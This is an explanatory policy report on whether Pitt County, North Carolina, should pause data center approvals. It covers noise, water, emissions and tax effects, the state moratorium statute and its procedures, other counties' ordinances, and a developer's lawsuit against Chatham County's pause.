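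Cooling designs that use less water tend to use more energy, as City of Charlotte staff told the council, and the extra fans and chillers can also make more noise. A board that requires the lowest possible water use may therefore get a higher electric load and a louder site, though in Pitt County that could still be a sensible trade.

Charlotte's staff concluded that the city could not require a particular cooling system, because the state building code governs that. They thought the city could require a water conservation plan with each application, though it would probably have to hire someone to review the plans. SB 730 would have required closed-loop cooling statewide. Without it, a county's strongest tools are probably the water utility's terms of service and a condition that the owner accepts in a conditional rezoning.

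### Noise at the machine and noise at the house

Data center noise is usually reported in dBA, or decibels adjusted for how well people hear different pitches. The scale is logarithmic, and an increase of 10 dBA sounds roughly twice as loud.

Chatham's staff told the planning board that a data center may have up to a dozen rooftop air handlers, producing roughly 85 to 100 dBA, and that one diesel generator produces about 110 dBA at close range. According to NCEJN's flyer, cooling systems produce 85 to 95 dBA, well above the World Health Organization's guidelines.

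These are levels near the equipment, but the health guidelines are for the noise that reaches people's homes. Sound from a single small source in the open drops by about 6 dBA each time the distance doubles. A fan that measures 95 dBA at 10 feet would measure about 59 dBA at 640 feet, close to the level of ordinary conversation, and about 53 dBA at a quarter of a mile. A wall or hill would lower the level further. Ten identical fans together would be about 10 dBA louder than one.

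Even 53 dBA could be a nuisance. The World Health Organization's recommended limits for night noise outside homes are around 40 to 45 decibels, depending on the source, and rural Pitt County is quiet at night. Cooling equipment runs around the clock, unlike a tractor or a sawmill. It can also produce a low hum, which travels farther and gets through walls more easily than higher-pitched sounds. The dBA scale gives low pitches little weight, so a site could meet a dBA limit and still keep its neighbors awake. In August, Charlotte's staff were still evaluating how to write a rule for humming.

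The available evidence lacks nighttime sound measurements from the property lines of North Carolina data centers with the cooling at full power. Without them, nobody can say how far a 100 MW site in Pitt would need to be from a house. Conditions differ by site, as Charlotte's staff pointed out. REBIC's *Data Centers in the Charlotte Region* (2026), a guide from the real estate and building industry, similarly criticizes public debate for treating data centers as a single uniform land use. That is a fair objection to blanket claims that data centers are loud, and also a good reason to ask each developer for a sound study that covers low frequencies and every generator running at once.

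### Backup generators and air pollution

A data center has to keep running when the grid fails, so most large ones have rows of diesel generators. These harm the health of people nearby by emitting nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and fine particles, which get deep into the lungs.

A site's generator emissions depend on the type of engine and the hours it runs. Suppose the 100 MW site has 100 MW of generators, and each runs at full power for 50 hours a year, mostly in tests. The federal limit for large emergency diesels allows up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour, or about 32 metric tons a year. The strictest federal standard for large generators allows 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, or about 3.4 metric tons a year.

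Fifty hours may be too high for a site that tests its engines only briefly and seldom loses power. It could become too low if data centers also run their backup generators when demand on the grid is high. The federal pledge that Duke signed encourages them to make the generators available at those times, as McLaughlin reported. This would help prevent blackouts and could save money on new power plants, but the generators would run on hot afternoons, when smog forms most easily.

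On-site power plants are a larger concern because they can run all day. Chatham's staff said the Colossus data center in Memphis had only 8 MW of grid power available and used natural gas turbines while the utility upgraded its lines. Other developers could do the same in places with weak transmission and a gas pipeline.

Pitt County can't set its own emission standards. Charlotte's staff said the city would need state or federal authorization to change air quality requirements, and a county is in the same position. The staff thought the city could ask for an air quality assessment with each application. They were also evaluating a rule that would allow fossil-fuel systems only for emergencies and testing, which would prohibit an arrangement like the one in Memphis.

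Some of the pollution from powering a data center in Pitt County would affect people who live near distant power plants. A Duke executive told Fortune that the growth in demand had delayed the closing of some coal units. Duke has suggested keeping a coal and gas plant at Belews Creek, near Winston-Salem, open until the end of 2040, according to *NC House passes data center regulation, pro-nuclear power bill* (Wagner, 2026). A county moratorium would do little to reduce this pollution if the developer built elsewhere in Duke's territory.

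### Property tax

Property tax is the strongest financial argument for a data center. The buildings and servers are worth a lot, and they don't add students to the county's schools. Loudoun County, Virginia, gets about $600 million a year in tax revenue from data centers and neighboring Prince William County about $400 million, according to Chatham's staff. In parts of rural Nebraska, data centers produce more than 100 times the property tax that the same land did as farmland, according to an industry group's report that Central Pines Regional Council cites.

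Neither is a good forecast for Pitt. The two Virginia counties have one of the largest clusters of data centers in the world. The Nebraska multiple is high partly because taxes on farmland are so low.

A rougher but more relevant estimate uses the Department of Commerce's equipment costs of $3.5 million to $5.3 million per megawatt. At those costs, a 100 MW site would hold $350 million to $530 million of equipment. At an illustrative county rate of 60 cents per $100 of value, the county would collect $2.1 million to $3.2 million in tax on that equipment in the first full year, plus the tax on the land and buildings. The estimate is probably low for an AI data center, since AI servers can cost several times as much per megawatt.

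The county's revenue would rise and fall because North Carolina taxes business equipment on its value each year, and servers lose value quickly. Commerce assumed that companies replace them every five and a half years, so revenue would fall as the servers aged and recover when new ones arrived. The council adds that the long-term value depends on how assessors treat the equipment. North Carolina counties also often recruit employers with grants that return part of their property tax, which could cancel much of the benefit.

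### The state's sales tax exemptions

Data centers also get tax breaks from the state. To qualify for the main exemption, a data center must receive at least $75 million in investment within five years and provide health insurance to its full-time workers. The law also sets a wage standard, but it doesn't apply in Tier 1 counties, according to the North Carolina Department of Revenue's *Important Notice* (2026). Pitt is a Tier 1 county, so a data center there wouldn't have to meet the standard.

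North Carolina also doesn't require a data center to create a minimum number of jobs to qualify for its tax exemption. Virginia requires 50 new jobs, and Illinois requires 20.

In 2015, legislative staff expected the exemption to cost $4 million a year. The Department of Commerce's estimates from April 2026 are much higher:

| Exemption | Existing data centers | If all 6,300 MW were built | Status in December 2026 |
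|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $20 million a year | $160 million a year | Repealed |
| Replacement equipment | $25–37 million a year | $205–308 million a year | In force |
| Equipment for new sites | Not estimated | $1.5–2.3 billion in total | In force |

The state budget that Stein signed on July 7, 2026, repealed the electricity exemption. Data centers now pay 7 percent sales tax on power for billing periods that began on or after August 6, according to EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026). Commerce modeled a 50 MW site with an electric bill of about $20 million a year. A 100 MW site with twice that bill would owe roughly $2.8 million a year in sales tax on its power.

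The exemptions that remain are worth more. Based on Commerce's figures, a new 100 MW site would avoid about $24 million to $37 million in sales tax on its first set of equipment. Some of that would otherwise have gone to local governments, because Pitt's sales tax includes a local share.

Gov. Stein had asked for more in June, when he proposed taking no new applications after 2026 and ending all the incentives by 2033 (Wagner, 2026, *Gov. Stein proposes phasing out North Carolina's tax incentives for data centers*). The Data Center Coalition replied that this would signal that the state was "closed for business" (Skibell, 2026, *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan*). Industry officials say the exemptions strongly influence where companies build. They also say the tax break on equipment leads operators to replace servers sooner (WFAE, 2026, *NC budget framework would roll back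 data centers' tax exemption*), which would help a county that taxes the new ones.

The evidence suggests that most projects would come without a tax exemption. The North Carolina Office of the Governor's *Sales & Use Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026) cites a report, commissioned by Georgia's state auditors, which found that 70 percent of the data centers there would have been built without one. The memo also notes that nearly all data center companies care more about getting power quickly than about tax treatment. But if Georgia's figure is right, the other 30 percent would not have come, and missing out on such a project is a real loss for a poor county hoping for one large taxpayer.

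All these costs are estimates, because companies never had to report what they saved. The budget legislation partly addresses this by requiring quarterly reports of the tax paid on electricity, the first due on October 30, 2026, but there is no such report for the equipment exemptions.

### Construction work and permanent jobs

A data center employs the most people during construction. Virginia's audit commission found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 1,500 workers on site at the busiest point. Once open, it employs about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors. Chatham's staff estimated that construction takes about two years once a company has its approvals. A campus that adds one building after another could keep crews working for much longer.

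Two years on one site is a good job for electricians and pipefitters, and a pause takes away their chance at it. Turner (2026), in *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents*, reports that at Charlotte's October hearing, workers asked the city council to lift its moratorium while residents asked for a longer one. It is uncertain how many of the jobs would go to Pitt residents. Specialist crews often travel from one data center to the next, though they still rent rooms and buy meals nearby.

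The industry's estimate for the whole state is far larger. The accounting firm PwC, in a study for the Data Center Coalition, found that data centers supported 87,380 North Carolina jobs in 2023 and $939 million in state and local taxes, according to WHQR's *Gov. Stein asks energy task force to consider overhaul or elimination* (2026). Studies of this kind count jobs at data centers, at their suppliers, and at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their pay. They usually don't subtract the jobs that the same money, land and electricity might have supported elsewhere. The state has no competing estimate, and Commerce told reporters that it lacked the information to calculate the economic benefits, as Mother Jones (2026) reported.

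A data center usually brings "far fewer jobs" than a manufacturing plant that uses as much electricity or costs as much to build, according to the memo from Stein's office. Meta's site in Forest City offered few jobs after construction, though Mason called the company an excellent neighbor whose staff volunteered after Hurricane Helene.

Pitt County has to weigh this against other possible uses of the land and power. The governor's office acknowledged that a data center may be one of the few investments of its size available to areas that can't support many new jobs. Parts of eastern North Carolina fit that description. Pitt has a better chance of attracting an employer that needs more workers, because it has a university, a large hospital system and hopes for an industrial megasite.

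## The state statute on moratoria

Pitt County's commissioners can stop accepting data center applications only as the current state law, the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*, allows. The legislature first explicitly authorized development moratoria in 2005. Much of the current statute concerns procedure, so a county with good reasons for a pause can still lose in court if it publishes a newspaper notice too late.

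Local governments used these pauses long before the AI boom. In a 2008 survey by the UNC School of Government, nearly 20 percent of the cities and counties that responded had adopted one in the previous three years. The pauses typically lasted six months, half as long as Pitt's proposal. Governments most often wanted time to write rules for a particular land use, as Pitt does.

### What a county may pause, and for how long

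A moratorium may cover any development approval required by law. In the school's summary of the statute, David Owens includes zoning permits, building permits and subdivision plats, the maps that divide land into lots.

The main limit on a moratorium's purpose is that a local government may not adopt one to write new plans or rules for residential uses. Pitt's planned UDO would cover houses as well as industry, so a pause on all building while the county writes it would probably be illegal. A pause on data centers alone should be legal, especially if the ordinance's stated purpose is to develop data center rules. Lovelady (2023), in *Hit the Pause Button*, thinks a county could also halt new homes if it lacked the water and sewer capacity to serve them.

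The statute sets no maximum length for a pause, but its length must be reasonable for the problem that prompted it and no longer than the county needs to fix it. Many local governments treat a year as the limit. An attorney told residents of Clyde, who wanted longer-term measures, that case law and guidance from the legislature limit a pause to roughly a year, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*.

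In August 2026, residents of Durham County and Greensboro asked for 32-month moratoria. That number probably comes from *Tahoe-Sierra*, a 2002 case in which the US Supreme Court considered 32 months of building moratoria around Lake Tahoe. The Court held that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking of private property that entitles the owner to compensation. It also noted that moratoria longer than a year might deserve special skepticism.

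The case is of limited help to those residents because it concerned the US Constitution. A North Carolina county would also have to show that it met the state statute and explain why its planners needed 32 months for work that other counties scheduled for 12.

### Public notice and the hearing

For a pause of 60 days or less, the county must hold one public hearing and publish a newspaper notice at least seven days beforehand. For a longer pause, such as Pitt's proposed one-year freeze, it must publish two notices in separate calendar weeks, the first 10 to 25 days before the hearing.

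Hillsborough, a town northwest of Durham, used both procedures in 2026. On May 11, its board told staff to arrange a hearing on a 60-day pause. The notice ran on May 20, and the board adopted the pause on May 27, 16 days after the board's request. Staff then published notices on June 10 and June 17 for a June 22 hearing on extending the pause to a year, according to the Town of Hillsborough's *Agenda Abstract* (2026). A county that expected an application any day might do the same, but it would have to hold two hearings.

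A county can skip the notice and hearing if there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety. Pitt County could hardly claim such a threat, since nobody has publicly proposed a data center there.

Mistakes in the notice can undo the decision. Stokes County, north of Winston-Salem, did not meet the state's notice requirements and so lost a rezoning of about 1,845 acres, along with a change that opened more than a dozen sites to data centers, according to Development Docket (2026). That error helped opponents of data centers, but a similar one in adopting a moratorium would help the developer.

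### What the ordinance must contain

The ordinance must include four written statements when the board adopts it. Gates County's *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development Approvals for Data Centers* is a short example that covers all four.

The first statement describes the problem, the alternatives to a moratorium the county considered, and why it found them inadequate. Gates cites a recent increase in inquiries about data centers and cryptocurrency mines. It lists their electricity and water use, noise, hazardous materials, electronic waste and poor fit with farmland, and explains that the county did not write its rules with them in mind. The county considered relying on its existing use permits or on "on-the-spot zoning amendments," but rejected both because they lacked specific standards, such as noise limits and setbacks (minimum distances from property lines).

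A county may find it hard to dismiss the alternatives to a moratorium, because some North Carolina governments wrote rules without one. Randolph County amended its data center ordinance to require closed-loop cooling and noise studies, according to Public Radio East's *Greensboro, Randolph officials take steps to address data centers*. Sanford and Lee County also updated their rules, after warning that a moratorium would create a "legal quagmire." Pitt would have to explain why it couldn't do the same, and its best answer may be that Randolph already had a data center ordinance to amend.

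Pitt would also have to describe a problem without pointing to an application. Alamance County's commissioners did this when they voted 5-0 for a one-year pause, although no data center had yet shown interest in the county, according to The Alamance News' *Commissioners decide*. The statute does not require a pending project, and a county can document a problem such as outdated rules without one.

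The second statement identifies the approvals that the county will pause and explains how pausing them will help. Gates County pauses special use permits, rezonings, building permits and all other development approvals for these facilities, except those for interior renovations that don't expand a facility's capacity or change its noise or outside appearance.

The third must give an end date and justify the length. Gates chose a year, and the ordinance justifies this with one sentence asserting that the duration is "reasonably necessary." A judge might want more, although the county's work plan fills all 12 months. The copy on the county's website has blanks where the start and end dates should be. If the signed version has them too, the ordinance doesn't meet the requirement for an end date.

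The missing dates have already caused confusion. *North Carolina Moratoria* gives December 17, 2025, as the reported date of adoption, while a presentation by the City of Charlotte (2026) gives June 2025. December is more likely, because Axios reported in February 2026 that Gates had acted "in recent weeks." If the December date is correct, the pause will expire around December 17, 2026.

The fourth statement sets out what the county will do during the pause, and when. This is Gates County's plan:

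| Months | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Study energy, water, noise and land use with local utilities and the UNC School of Government |
| 4–6 | Draft rules on zoning districts, setbacks, noise and utility capacity |
| 6–10 | Hold public workshops and Planning Board meetings |
| 10–12 | Get the Planning Board's recommendation, hold final hearings and vote |

Gates County may have fallen a little behind. In May 2026, about five months in, staff should have been drafting rules. At a workshop that month, an infrastructure specialist was still urging local leaders to decide what size and type of development they wanted, according to Citizen Portal's *Gates County workshop hears data-center briefing* (2026), an AI-written summary. Staff may have been drafting rules at the same time, and it is unconfirmed whether the county has adopted permanent ones.

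### Projects that a pause can't stop

Unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, a moratorium does not apply to a project that has any of the following:

- a valid building permit
- an approved site-specific vesting plan, which fixes the rules for one project, normally for two to five years
- substantial spending that the owner made in good faith because the government had already approved the development
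- a special use permit application that the county has accepted as complete
- a subdivision plat that the county accepted for review before the call for a hearing on the moratorium

The first three are forms of vested rights. Spending money is not enough to establish a vested right. If a company pays $5 million for a field and engineering plans because the zoning looks favorable, but has no approval to rely on, a moratorium can stop its project.

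A project can go years without a vested right. Backers of Greensboro's Dream Center presented plans for the campus, at Gateway Research Park, in January 2023. When the city council discussed its moratorium in August 2026, the project had no vested rights or active permits for its expansion, according to Govly's automated summary. City officials said the project still faced several regulatory hurdles before construction could begin, according to *Greensboro data center moratorium raises questions about Dream Center project* (Laissle, 2026).

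In Rowan County, by contrast, the hearing notice for a one-year pause exempted seven parcels owned by EDC Charlotte. These were probably part of the data center project near Long Ferry Road that had worried residents and done much to prompt the pause. If so, the county's moratorium covered all future data centers except that project.

Eco TIP (2026), a developer suing Chatham County over the county's pause, argues that its project was exempt.

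A company with a pending application may also benefit from the "permit choice" rule. If it submitted a complete application before the moratorium took effect, the county can suspend its review during the pause, but when review resumes, the company can choose between the rules in force when it applied and the new ones. The state Court of Appeals confirmed in a 2022 case from Ashe County that the application must be complete.

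### A calendar for Pitt County

The date of Pitt's hearing is unconfirmed, so the calendar below uses November 16, 2026, as an example. It assumes that the board voted on October 19 to schedule the hearing and that the county follows roughly the same work plan as Gates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 19, 2026 | The board votes to schedule a hearing |
| October 22 to November 6 | The first newspaper notice runs |
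| A later week, before the hearing | The second notice runs |
| November 16 | The board holds the hearing and adopts the pause |
| By mid-March 2027 | Staff finish studying the effects of data centers |
| By mid-May | Staff finish drafting permanent rules |
| By mid-September | The county finishes its workshops |
| By mid-October | The Planning Board makes its recommendation |
| October 21 to November 5 | The first notice of the final hearing runs |
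| November 15 | The board holds the hearing and adopts permanent rules |
| November 16, 2027 | The pause expires |

Under this schedule, if the commissioners wanted to change the draft on November 15, the pause would end the next day with the old rules still in force. A plan that ended in September would be safer for Pitt because it would leave time for a second vote or for notice of an extension.

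The four weeks between the October vote and the November hearing are also risky, because a developer who expects the moratorium can apply before it starts. Suppose a company submits a complete site plan on November 2 for industrial land where the county allows data centers by right. The moratorium would stop the review two weeks later. When the review resumes in November 2027, the company could choose to have its plan judged under the old rules, however strict the new ones are.

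If the company needs a special use permit instead, the result is less certain. Owens reads the exemption as covering only applications the county accepted before it called the hearing. He thinks the "call" is probably when the board authorizes staff to advertise the hearing, so November 2 would be too late. Lovelady applies that deadline only to subdivision plats. Under that reading, the company would be exempt from the moratorium once the county accepted its application as complete. The statute's wording fits Lovelady's reading better. The difference could matter in Pitt, where Compute North had to seek a special use permit for its cryptocurrency mine in 2021.

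Durham's municipal code is meant to close this gap. It treats a resolution scheduling a hearing as the call for that hearing and lets the government immediately stop accepting, reviewing and approving applications. That would discourage a rush of applications, but a developer might challenge the halt because the state statute does not mention one before the hearing. It is unconfirmed whether Pitt's October vote included anything similar.

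Fayetteville's council accepted a longer gap when it gave city staff four months to prepare a moratorium. City officials acknowledged that developers could submit plans in the meantime, but staff thought this unlikely because developers were waiting to see what the council would do, according to CityView's *Fayetteville City Council approves 4-month delay in data center moratorium*.

### Extending a pause or challenging it in court

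A county can extend a moratorium only if it has taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it promised in the original ordinance and new facts or conditions justify the extra time. The ordinance extending the moratorium must include the same four statements as the original and identify those new facts or conditions.

Under these rules, Pitt would have trouble defending an extension if it promised four workshops in its work plan and held none. It also couldn't extend the pause because the work took longer than expected, unless it could tie the delay to something new.

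Hillsborough's reasons for an extension look weak by this standard. Its staff said that the board does no business in July and that the town needed to study data centers further. The board presumably knew about its July break when it adopted the 60-day pause in May.

Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a court to block it. Trial and appeals courts must give these cases priority. Without it, a lawsuit could easily outlast a one-year pause. The county has the burden of showing that it followed the required procedure, so Pitt should keep proof of both newspaper notices. The developer would presumably have the burden on other questions, such as whether a year is unreasonably long, because the statute doesn't assign it to the county.

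### Which data centers to pause

The statute lets each government decide which projects to pause. Gates County, Durham County and Greensboro made very different choices:

| Government | What it paused | What it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Gates County | All data centers, cryptocurrency mines and similar facilities | Interior renovations that add no capacity and have no effect outside |
| Durham County | Data centers that fail any of the county's three tests | Sites under 100,000 square feet with closed-loop cooling and no diesel backup generators |
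| Greensboro | Data centers that demand more than 10 MW | Data centers of any floor area that demand 10 MW or less |

Gates has the hardest rule to evade, because a developer can't get around it by making a project smaller. But it could also apply to projects that nobody is worried about. The ordinance does not define a data center, so a phone company or hospital that wanted a new building for its servers might have to wait a year.

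Durham County's rule was the most contested. More than 60 people spoke at the August 24 hearing, according to the county's *Board of County Commissioners Regular Session Highlights from August 24, 2026* (2026). Many wanted no exemptions. One of them, farmer Emily Sutton, said she didn't want to compete with data centers for land (Platt, *Durham County Pauses Hyperscale Data Centers*, 2026).

On the other side, a speaker for the 400 companies and 55,000 employees of Research Triangle Park asked the board to pass the moratorium as written, according to ABC11's *Durham County leaders weigh data center moratorium with exemptions through 2027* (2026). The park is a large campus of technology and research companies that lies partly in Durham County.

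The commissioners approved the nine-month pause 4-1. Nida Allam, the board's vice chair, voted against it because she objected to the exemption for smaller data centers. "A delay for a company of nine months is monetary," she said, while the effects on residents' health and finances could last a lifetime (Public Radio East's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers*). Allam had also pushed for amendments to strengthen the pause (Platt, 2026, *Durham Data Center Loophole*).

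Allam had a point about the imbalance, since a company can apply again in nine months but the county can't easily remove a building once it is there. But the exemption is narrower than it sounds because a site has to pass all three tests, which should rule out the heaviest water use and diesel exhaust.

An exempt data center could still raise concerns about electricity use and noise. At an illustrative 200 watts per square foot, a 99,000-square-foot data center would draw about 20 MW. Running at full power all year, it would use as much electricity as roughly 14,000 North Carolina homes. The site could also have backup generators that run on natural gas. If the size limit applies to each building separately, a company could put several exempt buildings next to each other. Pitt could prevent this by applying the limit to the combined size of all buildings in a project.

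Two weeks after the vote, residents returned to the Durham board to ask for a stricter pause, arguing that smaller data centers could still do significant harm, according to ABC11's *Durham residents call for stricter data center pause* (2026).

Greensboro's limit deals with electricity directly. Council member Crystal Black called the proposal a "balanced solution" that would protect residents without stopping economic growth. The council first considered a 120-day pause and settled on 180 days, according to Govly. The city scheduled work sessions on subjects such as water and state policy during the pause.

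Ten megawatts is still a lot of power, enough for about 7,000 homes according to Watauga County's planning director, who described data centers of 1 to 10 MW as small. Data centers in that range could all go ahead in Greensboro. Clay County, in the far west of the state, set a much lower threshold, 2 MW, for its permanent ban.

A power limit is also harder to check than a limit on building size. Durham County commissioner Larissa Williamson said the county had "no enforcement powers over the electrical usage" and might not be able to tell whether a data center used only the amount it had certified. This is a bigger problem for permanent rules than for a pause, when planners could ask for the utility's record of how much power each applicant had requested. But they couldn't stop a company from opening at 9 MW and asking the utility for more later.

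By November, some Greensboro council members saw no need to extend the moratorium, Griffin reports in *Will Greensboro City Council extend data center moratorium?* On December 2, however, the city had a proposal to extend it for six months and apply it to all data centers, Moody (2026) reports in *Greensboro considers expanding data center moratorium*.

For data centers above 10 MW, the city would have to meet the statute's test for an extension, which includes showing new facts. Smaller ones would be paused for the first time, so the city would presumably need to explain why it now considers them a problem too. If Pitt started with a size limit and later dropped it, it would face the same task, with new notices and another hearing.

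## Chatham County: a developer sues over the pause

Chatham County, west of Raleigh, adopted a 12-month pause on February 11, 2026, while the developer Eco TIP West LLC was preparing land there for a 750 MW data center. The project would use almost as much power as all the data centers operating in North Carolina at the end of 2025 combined. Eco TIP West sued in April, and by mid-September a state judge had ruled in its favor, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*.

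### The site and the October letter

The land is in Triangle Innovation Point West, an industrial park of more than 400 acres in Moncure, in southeastern Chatham County. It is part of the Moncure Megasite, which state and local officials promoted for large factories, and is near the planned VinFast car plant, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). The company's manager, Kirk Bradley, chairs an investment firm in nearby Sanford and sits on the University of North Carolina's Board of Governors.

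Most of what is known about the project comes from Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), which gives only the company's side. The county rezoned the site for heavy industry in 2018, and the state then certified it as ready for industrial development. The company says it began work in 2022 on the data center, which would include cryptocurrency mining. In January 2025, Duke Energy studied the request for power and concluded that it had enough, which it expected to deliver between 2028 and 2030.

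Duke later asked for proof that the zoning allowed a data center. On October 29, 2025, a lawyer for the developer told the county attorney by email that the project would lose its place in Duke's queue without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon. He wrote that his client's "purchaser" needed the letter, so the developer apparently had a buyer for the land, though the complaint doesn't name one.

County planners issued a "zoning interpretation" the same day. It allowed data processing and hosting on the site with a special use permit, or by right if the site had public water and sewer. The next day the local water utility, TriRiver Water, confirmed that it could serve the land, and the planning director added a page stating that the use was allowed by right. Much of the lawsuit depends on how much legal weight those two pages carry.

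### From agenda item to pause in 22 days

On January 20, 2026, Chatham's commissioners added a data center moratorium to their agenda at the start of a regular meeting. When they asked about legal risks, county manager Bryan Thompson said the county could face some if it had active applications or projects, but "[w]e don't have that presently." According to Eco TIP West, Bradley had called Thompson about the project less than three months earlier. Thompson may have meant only that nobody had applied to build, since the company didn't submit its site plan until February 11.

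Thompson suggested a pause of six to eight months, but the commissioners settled on a year. At the February hearing, twelve people spoke for the pause and four against it. Three of those four worked for Eco TIP or on its project. The fourth was Michael Smith, president of the county's economic development corporation, who said homes make up 90 percent of the county's tax base. He estimated that a new data center would bring $2 billion in investment and $12 million in tax revenue, the latter presumably each year. The commissioners approved the pause unanimously.

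The county wrote in the ordinance that data processing facilities use "considerable amounts" of electricity and water, and that it needed time to write standards for them. *North Carolina Moratoria* lists several other county findings: greenhouse gas emissions, pollution, electronic waste, noise and gaps in the zoning categories. The pause covers unincorporated land outside the towns' extraterritorial jurisdictions. Chatham County (2026) announced the day after the vote that the pause will end on February 11, 2027, or when the county adopts new zoning rules, whichever comes first.

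### The claim that the whole pause is unlawful

Eco TIP first argues that the ordinance is invalid, which would end the pause for every developer in the county. It gives several reasons of varying strength.

The company's weakest argument is about wording. State law lets a county pause "development approvals," and the company says Chatham instead paused the "approval of new zoning regulation[s]," which would make no sense. But in the sentence the company quotes, the pause expires by February 11, 2027, "or on approval of new zoning regulation[s]." This most naturally means that new rules would end the pause early, as the county announced. A later section of the ordinance applies the pause to all development approvals.

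The company has a better argument about alternatives, which the statute requires a county to discuss. Chatham wrote that it had looked at alternatives and found none, without naming any. Gates County at least named two and gave a reason for rejecting them. Chatham could have named the option that neighboring Lee County chose, which was to update the rules without a pause.

Eco TIP also says a year is too long because the county could amend its zoning text in 90 days or less. That estimate leaves out the time needed to decide what the amendment should say. Staff planned four months of study and six to eight months for the amendment, or 10 to 12 months in total. Bradley himself told the commissioners that six months would be enough to consider new rules.

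The company also argues that the county can't use a pause to write rules about water and electricity, because it controls neither. It cites a 1995 federal case in which the court held that Wake County could not stop a permitted use by controlling its access to water. This could limit what Chatham puts in its rules, but the county could still write rules on noise, buffers and distance from houses. The company further argues that taking away by-right status would violate the state's limit on down-zoning, and that a pause to prepare that change is therefore illegal too.

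Eco TIP also alleges in its complaint that commissioners met privately with opponents of data centers before January 20, recruited them to speak and kept the company uninformed. It makes this claim "upon information and belief," meaning it suspects this but doesn't yet have proof. When it sued, it was still waiting for emails and texts it had requested from the county in March. Even if the company was surprised in January, its manager, lawyer and engineer all spoke at the February hearing before the vote.

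### The claim that this project is exempt

Eco TIP's second claim is that a valid pause still couldn't stop its project. It relies on three of the protections in state law, each with different facts behind it:

| Protection | What the company points to | Where the county could push back |
|---|---|---|
| A permit already issued | The October 2025 zoning interpretation, which has a permit number and which nobody appealed | Duke asked for the letter, and the county may not have required it before construction |
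| Money spent in reliance on approvals | $11,313,768 in invoices and 21 county, city and state approvals from 2022 and 2023 | Most of the approvals were for work that a factory would also need |
| A complete application filed before the pause | A site plan submitted at 3:09 p.m. on February 11, before that day's vote | The zoning ordinance didn't require the review for which the company submitted it |

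The spending claim is probably the hardest to judge from the complaint. The approvals covered demolition of an old industrial plant, grading, water and sewer lines, a driveway and a sign. A company might do all of that to prepare an industrial park for any buyer. One permit, from March 2023, was for a "retaining wall/sound wall," which fits a data center somewhat better. The complaint doesn't break down the $11.3 million by date, so it's unclear how much the company spent after the county confirmed that a data center was allowed.

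Planning staff told Eco TIP West to send its site plan to the county's Appearance Commission. On February 18, a planner took the plan off the commission's agenda because of the moratorium. The company concedes that the zoning ordinance doesn't require this review and that the commission couldn't have rejected the plan. It still has a fair complaint if the county told it that the review was mandatory and then argued in court that the application didn't count.

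On March 2, the company sent the county attorney a letter with its permits and invoices. She replied on March 17 that the planning department had "carefully reviewed" them and decided that the project was not exempt, but she gave no reasons. Her reply is the county's only documented answer to the exemption claim. The county had not yet filed a response in court when North State Journal covered the suit, and its later legal arguments are unconfirmed.

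### What the judge decided

According to Law360's headline, the judge exempted the developer from the pause, but according to its summary, the judge "rejected" the moratorium, which could mean that it is void for everyone. The headline is more specific, so an exemption for this project is the safer reading, and the pause may still apply to other developers. The judge's reasons are unconfirmed, as are any appeal, settlement or award of damages.

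The difference matters well beyond Chatham:

| Ruling | Effect in Chatham | Lesson for other counties |
|---|---|---|
| The project is exempt | Eco TIP can continue under the old rules, and others must wait | Check for earlier approvals before adopting a pause |
| The ordinance has inadequate findings | Any developer can apply until the county adopts a valid pause or new rules | Name the alternatives and explain the schedule |
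| The planned rules would be illegal down-zoning | The county can't use a pause to prepare them | Many other pauses are open to the same attack |
| The county wins on both claims | Eco TIP must wait, and new rules may apply to it | Site preparation and a zoning letter may not protect a developer |

A Superior Court ruling doesn't bind judges in other cases, though lawyers for other developers would certainly cite it. A published decision by the state Court of Appeals would bind trial courts across North Carolina. But a decision based on Eco TIP's invoices would do little to help a company that had spent nothing.

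Losing could also be expensive for a county. According to the complaint, state law requires a judge to award attorney's fees to a company that proves the county violated the company's right to choose between old and new rules, or broke an unambiguous limit on the county's authority. Eco TIP asked for those fees and for damages of more than $25,000, which is the usual threshold for a Superior Court case and so gives little indication of how much the company thinks it lost.

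The developer may not have lost much construction time to a year's delay, since Duke didn't expect to deliver power before 2028. But a data center takes about two years to build, so opening in 2028 would require starting in 2026. The bigger threat was probably that the county would use the year to write rules the project couldn't meet.

### Why Pitt's position is different

Chatham had a known developer, land where data centers were allowed by right, a written zoning interpretation and a request in Duke's queue. None of these is documented for Pitt, so an exemption like Eco TIP's would leave a Pitt moratorium intact unless a company already had approvals there.

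Pitt's commissioners would need to check that before relying on it. In Chatham, planners answered a request for a zoning letter in a day or two, and three months later the commissioners heard that there was no active project. Before the board votes, Pitt's staff could search for similar letters and for grading and building permits on large industrial tracts. They could also ask local utilities about large power requests, though the utilities might refuse to identify customers.

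Pitt's possible megasite could create the same problem later. Chatham rezoned its site in 2018 to attract factories, and seven years later a lawyer asked whether the zoning also allowed a data center.

### Chatham's search for rules

The planning board held a special meeting on data centers on April 14, two months into the pause. Its chair, Mary Roodkowsky, hoped the county could find a way to welcome them without excessive water use, noise or higher electric bills for poorer households. She also wanted to know whether data centers could broaden the tax base. But she warned that the county had to set its expectations now because adding restrictions later would be difficult, according to the Chatham County Planning Board.

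The county had to define what it wanted to regulate. Planner Hunter Glenn showed the board the county's own data center, where four physical machines run about 99 virtual servers. A 30-kilowatt generator backs up half of that building. Both this facility and Eco TIP's project could reasonably be called data centers, but the project would draw 25,000 times as much power as the generator can produce.

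The board also had practical questions that staff couldn't fully answer. Roodkowsky asked where the heat from the cooling equipment would go. George Cianciolo, another member, worried that a company might win approval for one design and want to build something different three years later. Glenn suggested that the new rules could cover changes to approved site plans.

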